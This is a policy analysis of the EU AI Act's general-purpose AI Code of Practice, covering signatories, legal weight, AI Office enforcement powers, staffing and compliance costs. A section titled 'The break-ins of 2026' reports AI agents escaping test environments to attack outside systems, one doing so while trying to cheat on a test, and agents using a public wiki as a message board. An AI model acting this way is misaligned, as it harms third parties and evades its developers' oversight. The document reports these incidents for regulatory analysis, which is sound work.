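On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties for general-purpose models took effect, the Commission published the first list of signatories. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code was no surprise. In a lobby paper on the second draft, it had called the text "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU, and its chief lobbyist had said that it would not sign without major changes. Meta now has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

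By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Still missing were Meta and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese developers of some of the strongest models that anyone can download. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had campaigned against binding rules for their models in 2023, had signed. Many of the other signatories are small firms that have probably never trained a model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter does not affect them for now.

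xAI's partial signature means that it has to prove compliance with the transparency and copyright rules by other means. It is also a sign of which rules companies disliked most. An anonymous member of a nonprofit working on AI governance told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had resisted outside evaluation and safeguards, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Music, books and news articles are training data for every large language model, so the copyright chapter affects how companies build all their models. The safety chapter mostly asks for a more thorough version of work that leading labs had already begun.

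The signatories and the AI Office held the first meeting of a joint task force in January 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*). The AI Office chairs the task force, and its members coordinate on guidance, research and technical developments. This is a sensible place to work out what "state of the art" means in practice, but critics of the drafting process could raise the same objection to it, because only signatories can join.

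### What signing is worth in law

Providers' legal duty remains in Article 55 of the AI Act, and signing the Code does not make it binding in the way a law is. The Commission and the board of national officials confirmed in August 2025 that the Code is an adequate way for providers to show they comply with the Act. If Heron's lab missed the Code's five-day deadline for reporting the hospital breach, the AI Office would still have to decide whether the lab had violated the Act's duty to report "without undue delay". The missed deadline would be strong but not conclusive evidence of a violation.

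Following the Code does not guarantee that a lab will avoid penalties, either. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but only standards bring a presumption of conformity. If a standard for model testing existed and Heron's lab followed it, the AI Office would have to assume that the lab complied with the duties the standard covered until someone showed otherwise. Under the Code, the lab has to show that it complied, and the AI Office can find that the lab's risk levels were too lenient even if the lab completed every step.

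Signing still has clear practical advantages. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement against signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, which makes the process more predictable for them. Signatories can also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, but Meta refused despite these incentives.

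The 2024 Act allowed the Commission to give the Code general validity across the EU, but the Digital Omnibus removed this power. The Commission might never have used it, because fewer companies would probably have signed the Code if they had expected it to become compulsory.

### Did competitiveness pressure change the safety content?

The drafters were under strong pressure. In February 2025, a week after Meta and Google had criticised the Code, Virkkunen promised at the Paris summit that it would not create "any extra burden". In its April letter, the American mission called the Code excessively burdensome and asked the Commission to pause the Act, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Corporate Europe Observatory. The companies' lobby papers used the same language of innovation as the Commission. If this pressure had shaped the safety chapter throughout, the duties that cost frontier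 labs most would probably have become lighter with each draft.

The changes in the table are more mixed. The chairs kept outside evaluation and defined it more precisely, although developers had fought it. They added deadlines for reporting incidents and a safety margin, and dropped the option of justifying a release with a cost-benefit analysis. All four remaining risks involve catastrophic or very large-scale harm, the concern of the frontier safety agenda. The provisions they weakened concern discrimination, whistleblowers, publication and the timing of reports.

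The order of events also makes the turn a less convincing cause. The chairs divided the list of risks in December 2024, after the Draghi report but before the Compass, Vance's speech and Virkkunen's promise. The companies' greatest source of power came earlier, when lawmakers made the Code voluntary in the Act itself. The chairs would therefore have needed the largest developers to sign in any political climate. One civil society participant described the chairs' problem as giving companies "enough to get them to sign".

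The competitiveness turn probably made concessions easier to justify, especially on discrimination, where the chairs had a choice, the companies wanted the weaker version and the Commission had just promised no extra burden. No one can know whether the chairs would have kept discrimination on the list in 2023. The concession on discrimination matters little for the control of frontier AI, because discrimination by AI systems falls mainly under the high-risk rules.

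The loss of openness matters more. The AI Office receives the full Model Report, but researchers and journalists may get only a summary, so they are less likely to notice mistakes the AI Office misses. Part of the loss is theoretical, because many labs already published reports on their new models before the Code, as its first draft noted. But a lab can end a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient, and the Code now obliges it to publish only what is necessary for dealing with systemic risk.

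Employees could also notice that Heron's report was wrong. The first draft would have required the lab to tell them about an AI Office mailbox for complaints once one was running, but the final text doesn't require this. The chairs considered existing legal protection inadequate and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated channel where employees could report anonymously, with the same rights they have when reporting to national authorities.

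## Enforcement by the AI Office

By the end of July 2026 the AI Office had the kind of reporting channel the Code's chairs had asked for. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), people who work with AI providers can use it to report possible violations securely. Companies that build on someone else's model have a separate channel. On 2 August the Office gained the power to act on such reports. The competitiveness turn had left frontier developers' duties in place, so the value of those duties now depended on how well the Office could check compliance and how willing it was to punish breaches.

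### The four powers

The Commission has four main powers over the providers of general-purpose models, which the AI Office uses on its behalf. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, lists them by article:

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
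| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If the AI Office doubts the lab's report on the hospital break-in in the Heron example, it can send the lab a request for information with a deadline. If the lab ignores the request or gives incomplete or misleading answers, the Commission can fine it for that, even if Heron's safeguards were excellent.

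If the answers leave doubts, the Commission can test Heron or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also begin with a test when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The lab has to give the testers access, and a refusal can again lead to a fine.

The Commission can then require the lab to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised serious and well-founded concern. An AI Office that could not test models properly would therefore struggle to use this power. Before requiring anything, the Office usually holds a "structured dialogue" with the lab, and the Commission can make any commitments the lab offers there legally binding.

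In extreme cases the Commission can have a model withdrawn or recalled. If Heron runs only on the lab's servers, withdrawing it would mean cutting off European customers. A recall would achieve little against a model that anyone can download, because the lab cannot delete copies on other people's computers.

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A lab with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could pay up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover.

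### Rules for testing and fining

The AI Act left the details of evaluations and fines to a later regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation took effect on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers did.

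Under the regulation, the Commission's testers can ask for access to a model's source code, its parameters and the computers it runs on, and they can inspect and change the state of the system while they use it. The Commission can demand at least as much access as the lab's own employees have. It can also make the lab switch off logging of what the testers do, so that the lab can't study the tests and prepare its next model for them.

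When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider their ties to AI companies, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months. Experts who are both independent and experienced could be hard to find, because many specialists in testing frontier models have worked for the labs. The Commission can appoint members of its scientific panel without a public call.

The regulation also lets the Commission act before it opens a case. If a model poses an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and there appears to be a breach, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act do not mention interim measures, so a provider might argue in court that a regulation on procedure cannot create them.

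Companies get some protection. A provider has at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages, and its outside lawyers can read the Commission's file. The Commission can impose a fine for up to five years after a breach ends. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

The Commission adopted these rules a week before the Digital Omnibus took effect. If it had wanted to go easy on frontier developers, it could have asked for less access and left out interim measures without many people noticing.

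### The year without powers

Between August 2025 and August 2026, the AI Office could talk to providers but not compel them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, calls the Office's approach in that period "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The case of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, showed the limits of cooperation in the spring of 2026. Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations to test before a wider release. European officials wanted to examine it because they feared that attackers could use such a model to find weaknesses in important computer systems. According to the IAPP, Anthropic declined to meet MEPs and representatives of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short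 notice.

OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own new model at about the same time. KFGO, an American radio station, quoted Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier contrasting a company that was "proactively offering" access with another whose talks with the Commission were less advanced. The Decoder reported that the Commission had not yet decided whether ENISA, the AI Office or the Office's parent department would get the access.

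Anthropic relented at the end of May and agreed to let ENISA into Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Cornelißen reports that by 10 September ENISA was testing both Mythos 5, a later version, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

ENISA supports the AI Office but is a separate agency, and it joined Project Glasswing by invitation. Regnier had said that once the Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed. That prospect may have helped change Anthropic's mind, although Anthropic also had a commercial interest in good relations with European governments.

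The Commission still has to wait until August 2027 to enforce the rules on models that were on the market before August 2025. This concession matters less for frontier safety as time passes, because labs replace their strongest models within months. The models involved in the 2026 incidents were recent.

### Staff and scientists

When enforcement began, people outside the Commission had little evidence of how well it could examine a frontier model, and the size of its staff was the best available clue. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) gives a slightly higher figure, from Virkkunen's reply to a Polish MEP, Piotr Müller. She said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, most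 of them with technical backgrounds. The counts may be from different dates, or one may include people the other left out. By either count, less than a third of the Office's staff worked on safety.

More than 30 companies received requests for information in August, roughly one for each member of the safety unit. Some of those companies probably have no model with systemic risk, but a single full evaluation can occupy several specialists for weeks. The workload will also grow if the computing threshold soon covers many more models, as the Code's drafters feared.

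The Commission can also call on its Scientific Panel. According to the European Commission, the panel's 60 independent experts serve renewable two-year terms, and most work in academia. Members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who led parts of the work on the Code, and the chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on AI risk. The panel first met shortly before enforcement began, more than a year after the Commission adopted the rules for setting it up.

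A simple majority of the panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model and request measures. It can also lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the computing threshold. The panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider if a third of its members, or 20 people, agree.

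The Office's lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist known for his work on verifying and controlling AI systems. He is also listed as a panel member. The Commission's job description for him includes innovation and AI adoption as well as testing and evaluation, so his role is not limited to safety.

Britain built its capacity without first passing a law on frontier AI. In 2023 the government started what is now the AI Security Institute with £100 million and recruited researchers from leading labs. It gave the institute no power to demand access to a model, fine a developer or stop a release. A lab can ignore the institute's findings or stop cooperating, whereas a lab that refuses the AI Office risks a fine. But the institute could spend its first years learning to test models while EU officials were still writing the rules, and a regulator without that practice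 may have to rely on the labs' own results.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had left a closed test environment and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Stan described the incident as the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test environment and attacking another company's working systems. The agent was trying to cheat on the test OpenAI had set.

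Anthropic announced at the end of July that its models had broken into three other organisations (Fortune, 2026). These attacks also happened during tests. The EU held talks with OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

Cornelißen's timeline lists more cases reported in September. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. On 11 September, researchers described an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out in May on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Models from Meta were also involved in hacking incidents that summer.

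The Graz case raised the question of whether OpenAI had reported in time. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but Regnier would not say when it arrived. OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the agents' use of the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. The Code's longest deadline for a first report is 15 days, which OpenAI may have met if it reported to the Commission long before it spoke publicly. It is also uncertain whether misuse of a wiki is a serious incident under the Act.

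Regnier responded on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

### From a questionnaire to an investigation

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler thought they were more demanding than the title suggested and showed that the Office expected providers to have checked whether the rules applied to them, prepared their documentation and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information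 requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI and Anthropic received the August requests. Regnier said the requests had two strands, one on safety and security and the other mainly on copyright and transparency. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, reports that they went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic were in close contact with it, and the Commission did not say whether they had received a formal request.

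In October Virkkunen was more specific. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October that she had named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms as recipients in an interview. On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. The two labs had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

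A general questionnaire most likely went out in August, followed by targeted requests to the two labs by early October. The two labs may also have been included in the August round, since Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. She said the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Five days later in Dublin, she listed external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used as further topics.

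The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss the loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring new models and the use of AI to improve AI. In November the Commission asked the two labs for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the labs had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

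Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the Commission's questions about European victims to October. Either the Commission asked about them twice or the two accounts date the same letters differently. Either way, by 6 December the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected it to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January.

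Euronews called the case an investigation in October, but proceedings legally begin only when the Commission formally opens them with a view to a possible fine. It can use its other powers before then. Four months after enforcement began, there was no public record that the Commission had conducted a formal evaluation under Article 92, required any measures or imposed a fine.

### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

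The two labs may have a defence regardless of how careful they were. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced by Springlex (2024), also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Lawyers argued in October that the Act did not cover the break-ins because they happened during tests.

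Whether Article 55 applied depends largely on whether the models were already on sale in the EU. The exclusion ends when a model reaches the market, so Article 55 still binds a lab that tests a model it already sells. Stan called Sol a flagship, which suggests that OpenAI was already selling it, but OpenAI said a second model was also involved. Cornelißen reports that in September the Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

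Before a model is on the market, the Commission could rely on Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce risks that stem from a model's development. That wording would have little effect if the duty began only at release. The duty to notify the Commission can also start before release.

A lab could answer that Article 55 applies only to providers of general-purpose models. If the definition excludes models still in testing, such a model legally has no provider yet. On this reading, the article's mention of development means that a lab must look back at the risks of development once it releases the model. But OpenAI and Anthropic are already providers of other models, so the Commission could argue that their general system for managing risk failed. According to Stanciuc's summary of the Bloomberg report, people familiar with the matter similarly said that the incidents could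 count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The exclusion in Article 2 also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". A lab whose agent reached the internet by mistake would argue that it never meant to run such a test. The Act's definition supports that argument, because it describes a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. A court would probably look at what the lab had planned, even though Hugging Face's live systems were part of the real world.

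Timing is a further difficulty, because the labs disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and the attacks on the three organisations before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August 2026. EU law does not allow heavier penalties than those that applied at the time of the offence, so the labs could argue that a fine for the break-ins would be retroactive. The Commission could more easily defend a fine for later conduct, such as continued weaknesses in a lab's security, a late incident report or a misleading reply to its questions.

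Article 55 also concerns risks "at Union level". This may be why the Commission keeps asking which European organisations the agents affected. The Graz wiki is in the EU, but it is a weak example of large-scale harm.

Suppose Heron escapes from a test two months before its planned release and damages a company's systems in Lyon. On the labs' reading, the AI Office cannot punish the lab for the escape, but the lab must consider it when assessing Heron's risks if it releases the model. On the Commission's likely reading, the lab has already broken Article 55 by testing Heron without adequate precautions. The difference is greatest if the lab never releases Heron, because on the labs' reading the Act would then never cover the escape.

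The French police could still investigate, and the company in Lyon could sue under French law. The gap concerns whether the AI Office can intervene while a lab is developing a dangerous model, when intervention would do the most good.

### The 2024 law, the turn or neither

The 2024 text of the AI Act already contained the research exclusion, the definition of a general-purpose model, the year without fines and the longer deadline for older models, so the competitiveness turn caused none of them. Legislators could have closed the testing gap in the Digital Omnibus, but they adopted it on 29 June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The competitiveness turn did set that law's agenda of reducing burdens, so a proposal to extend the AI Act to unreleased models would have met resistance.

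The AI Office's small staff is harder to explain. The 2024 AI Act created powers that need technical experts, but the EU did not give the office enough of them. There is no sign that the competitiveness turn led to cuts in the safety unit, and new regulators are often short of staff, especially when they compete for specialists with some of the best-paying companies in the world.

But since 2025 the Commission has had plenty of chances to give the Office more money. If a post costs €150,000 a year, doubling a 40-person unit would cost €6 million a year. Von der Leyen's plan for gigafactories included a €20 billion fund. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because much of the fund was to come from existing programmes and other investors, but the gap between them suggests that cost was never the main obstacle. More likely, nobody with influence over the budget made the safety unit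 a priority. The competitiveness turn, which gave the Office new work on innovation and on supervising AI systems, probably contributed to that.

The pace of enforcement gives little reason to think the competitiveness turn made officials timid. The Commission opened its first Digital Services Act case, against X, in December 2023, about four months after the largest platforms had to comply, and fined the company two years later. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, it will have moved about as fast as it did before the turn. Fortune also noted that the EU had imposed billions of euros in fines on large technology companies in the last week of July 2026, so it was not avoiding confrontation with American firms in general.

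The comparison with X is imperfect because agents from two leading labs had broken into other companies' systems before the AI Office's powers began, which gave the Commission a more urgent reason to act. The Office has also started with its mildest power. Nobody outside the Commission can tell whether it was building a careful case, lacked the staff to go faster or wanted to avoid trouble with Washington.

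### Demands for tougher enforcement

Members of the European Parliament have pressed the Commission on both the law and how it is applied. Voss, Benifei and van Sparrentak have criticised the gaps in the law. Voss proposed compulsory testing before release, which would close much of the testing gap and go further than the 2024 Act.

The open letter to the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet, focused on existing powers. The MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined the three policy groups behind it. According to Uuk, they wanted the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, with fines and the removal of models from the market. They argued that the latest models had acquired dangerous hacking abilities, that capable systems had already attacked European computers, and that full enforcement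 would benefit European companies.

The Commission says that enforcement is under way. In September Regnier insisted that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and no longer "just a set of rules on paper". That was an exaggeration, since the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 and the AI Office had so far only asked questions. Virkkunen was more careful in Dublin, saying that the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps" (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). She has also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Under the Act, the company makes that decision unless the Commission uses its power to stop the release.

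The letter's signatories are right that letters alone will not establish whether a lab's safety claims are true. But going straight to fines would be risky for the Commission while the Act's scope is disputed, because a defeat in court could confirm that models in testing are exempt. Evaluating a model already on sale would avoid that problem and give the first public indication of whether 40 people, with outside help, can examine a frontier model as thoroughly as the law allows.

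## What the safety rules cost European companies

The open letter of November 2026 claimed that full enforcement would benefit European companies. The competitiveness turn was based on the opposite view, that safety rules hold those companies back. The Commission has tried to estimate the cost of the AI Act twice, in 2021 when it proposed the law and in 2025 when it proposed to delay part of it. Both estimates covered rules on AI systems, such as CV-sorting software, but not the duties on frontier models.

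### The €10,000 estimate

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission used figures from a study by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) and two consultancies. They estimated how many hours an average firm would spend on each requirement and multiplied these by average labour costs in the information and communication sector. They assumed an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop.

| Requirement | Cost | Who pays |
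|---|---|---|
| Data quality | €2,763 | Provider |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Provider |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Provider |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 | Provider, unless it already follows standard practice |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Company using the system |

The first three rows add up to €10,780, which the Commission rounded to €10,000 and treated as the maximum for a provider that follows normal business practice. It assumed that such a provider would do a third of the work even without the law, which left €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4% of the system's cost. For the few systems that need an outside inspection, it added €3,000 to €7,500.

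The Commission estimated the total cost for the EU by taking 4–5% of €65 billion, the highest forecast of AI investment in 2025, which comes to about €3 billion. It then assumed that 5–15% of systems would be high-risk, which reduced the total to €100–500 million, plus about €100 million for inspections.

That total depends heavily on the share of AI systems classed as high-risk, which the Commission estimated before legislators had settled the list of high-risk uses. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Voss (2022) argued that the definition was too broad for a 10% share to be plausible and asked for a new assessment.

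The cost per system depends even more on whether the provider already has a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) estimates that building one from scratch costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. The Commission left this cost out on the grounds that most companies making AI systems already had one, and its staff said that including it would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021).

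The assumption is reasonable for a maker of medical devices but doubtful for a start-up selling hiring software. Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022), a cost analysis for smaller companies, uses the example of a firm with 150 employees that spends €3.4 million a year on AI research and development. The Commission's €10,000 would be 0.3% of that budget. A new quality management system would cost almost 10% of it at CEPS's upper estimate.

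### Outside estimates

The most famous figure in this debate is wrong. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, calculated that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. Tech Monitor reported that the Commission called this "largely overstated". CEPS explained that the table's five rows add up to €29,277, or 17% of the cost of the model system. A company would pay that much only if it met none of the requirements already. The think tank had apparently applied that 17% to all AI investment in Europe, although most AI systems have no such obligations.

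Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) still used the €31bn figure five years later, in the headline *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. She heads DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, and put the initial cost for a 50-person company at €320,000 to €600,000, with up to €150,000 a year after that.

Her upper figure seems to combine three amounts from the German AI Association: €200,000 for certification, €100,000 for staff and €300,000 in operating costs, which her own footnote describes as annual. The lower figure comes from the 2021 study and is close to CEPS's cost estimate for a new quality management system. But she applied it to makers of machines and medical devices, which are the companies most likely to have such a system already.

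Germany's Federal Statistical Office, which has less of a stake in the rules, also estimated costs far above the Commission's. In 2024 it estimated that bringing a high-risk system into compliance would cost about $600,000, plus another $100,000 a year, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Commission's €10,000 estimate therefore seems to fit a company that already has most of the procedures in place. A small firm starting from nothing could plausibly pay several hundred thousand euros.

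### What the Digital Omnibus was supposed to save

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) contains the calculations behind the Digital Omnibus. For the changes to the AI Act, they are:

| Proposed change | Calculation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter documentation for small mid-caps | 25% of €8,000 × 1,250 companies | €2.5 million |
| Later start of the high-risk rules | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
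| No duty to train staff in AI | €1,000 × 222,750 companies | €222.75 million |
| No registration of systems exempted from the high-risk class | 2.5 hours at €40 × 1,485 companies | €148,500 |
| Supervision by the AI Office instead of national authorities | 62 posts × €60,000 | €3.7 million, for governments |

The total is €297–433 million a year. The Commission's staff acknowledged that there were "no reliable calculations" of what the Act costs companies because most of it did not yet apply, and the table shows how much they had to guess.

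The 34% is meant to be the extra cost of complying without harmonised standards, and comes from a survey of companies that had volunteered to apply parts of the Act early. Of these, 20% expected their costs to rise by more than 80%, 13.33% by 50–80%, and 26.67% by 20–50%. The rest gave no figure. The average is 34% if those companies count as zero (0.2 × 80 + 0.1333 × 65 + 0.2667 × 35), and about 57% if they are excluded. The survey had 44 respondents, but these percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, so probably only 15 or 30 companies reached this question and 9 or 18 gave a figure.

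The largest saving, on staff training, is a guess of €1,000 per company multiplied by the number of companies with ten or more employees that use AI. The training and registration duties survived in a lighter form, which will save companies something, but without those two items the total falls to €74–210 million. Most of the remaining savings come from the delay and will end when the rules start or the standards are ready.

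These figures exclude what people lose while the protections are delayed. The Commission's staff acknowledged that the delay could postpone benefits for fundamental rights and called this proportionate, but did not estimate the monetary value of those benefits.

Most of the larger savings the Commission has publicized would come from changes outside the AI rules. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) promised savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 from the whole Digital Omnibus package, which also changes rules on data protection, cookie banners and cybersecurity reporting. The AI changes account for at most a third of the package's yearly savings. Another €150 billion a year is supposed to come from a digital identity wallet for businesses.

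Even €433 million is about 0.05% of the €791 billion in value that Europe's information and communication technology sector added in 2022. No row in the table concerns Articles 51 to 55, so the Commission claimed no savings for frontier developers.

### What the Code costs a frontier developer

The Code of Practice contains no cost estimate, only the remark that work on systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources". To roughly estimate the cost for Heron, the imaginary model from the discussion of the Code, suppose a specialist costs the lab €250,000 a year and the lab tests for all four listed risks.

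| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own tests | 4 risks × 5 specialists × 3 months | €1.25 million |
| Outside evaluators | 4 risks × €250,000 | €1 million |
| Computing power for tests | Lump sum | €0.5 million |
| Framework, Model Report, updates and incident monitoring | 3 specialists × 1 year | €0.75 million |
| Total | | €3.5 million |

If Heron's training run costs €50 million, in line with the European Commission's estimate for a run at the threshold, evaluations and reports add 7% to the cost. If it costs €1 billion, the price Draghi expected for the next generation of models, they add 0.35%. The assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the added cost would still be below 1% for the largest models.

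The table leaves out safeguards and security, which could cost more than the tests. A lab has commercial reasons to pay for much of these protections anyway, because a thief who copies Heron's parameters gets a €50 million model for free.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) gives a lower range, 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations. It estimated the cost of complying with the Parliament's draft rules, the strictest under consideration at the time, before the Code existed. The group campaigns for strict rules and used the result to argue for them. The analysis also probably divides by a larger figure, since total investment should include more than the final training run.

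The additional cost is smaller than either estimate, because leading labs already do much of this work. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the draft safety measures with the published documents of more than a dozen companies. For most of the measures, it finds relevant passages from at least five companies. These passages do not prove that the companies do what they describe, and the paper does not check whether the practices would satisfy the Code. But a lab that already tests for cyberattack skills pays only for any extra testing the Code requires.

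American labs would also have similar duties at home if the EU repealed its rules. California's law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes, and the law covers models they use only internally.

The smallest developers covered by the rules have a stronger case against the cost. A training run of 10^25 operations gets cheaper every year as chips get faster, but the cost of hiring specialists does not fall. If a company can train such a model for €10 million, the same €3.5 million adds 35% to its training cost. Even if the company is exempt from outside evaluation, the first and last rows of the table still add €2 million, or 20%.

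### Mistral and the few European developers

Few European companies face these costs, since the Code's drafters expected only 5 to 15 providers worldwide to have models with systemic risk. Mistral is the clearest European case, because the research group Epoch AI has estimated that training its Large 2 model, released in July 2024, took about twice the computing power at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

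Mistral campaigned against binding duties and signed the executives' letter asking for a pause, but then signed the Code. These positions are compatible, because a company that would prefer to have no duties can still choose the route with the least legal risk once it has them.

The rules did not seem to deter investors. In September 2025, a month after the duties took effect, Mistral raised €1.7 billion in a round led by ASML, which had signed the same letter. The Code's estimated cost for one model is 0.2% of that sum. Mistral is still far behind the largest American labs, which each year spend many times what Mistral raised on computing power alone.

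### Other explanations for Europe's lag

The AI Act came too late to cause the gap that Draghi measured. He blamed scarce capital, a divided market and expensive energy, and found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones.

Training a model at the threshold on chips from 2023 takes roughly 10 gigawatt-hours, so if European power costs €0.10 more per kilowatt-hour, the price difference adds €1 million. For a run 20 times larger it adds €20 million, while the cost of the Code's evaluations and reports hardly changes. Chips cost much more than electricity, and their cost also grows with the size of the run, so capital matters most for a company trying to reach the frontier.

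Fragmentation is harder to measure. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund estimated that trade barriers within Europe were equivalent to a tariff of about 44% on goods and 110% on services. It inferred these barriers from how little European countries trade with each other, so the figures also include the effects of differences in language and taste, which no law could remove. Anu Bradford, a Columbia law professor, argued in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe lags because of its divided digital market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and failure to attract foreign talent.

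Regulation can still do damage. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by the economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, found that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared after the data protection law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. This is probably the best evidence for the premise behind the competitiveness turn. But the GDPR applies to almost every company that handles personal data, including one-person app developers, whereas Article 55 covers a few companies that can spend tens of millions on a single model.

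### Products that reached the EU late

Several American AI products did arrive late in Europe, and their makers or regulators pointed to other laws:

- Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard in June 2023 after the Irish data protection authority asked for more information, and released it a month later.
- Apple released its AI features for the iPhone in October 2024 but did not offer them on iPhones in the EU until the following spring. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open up to competitors.
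- Meta paused the European launch of its assistant in June 2024, when the Irish authority objected to its plan to train on users' public posts. A limited version followed in March 2025.

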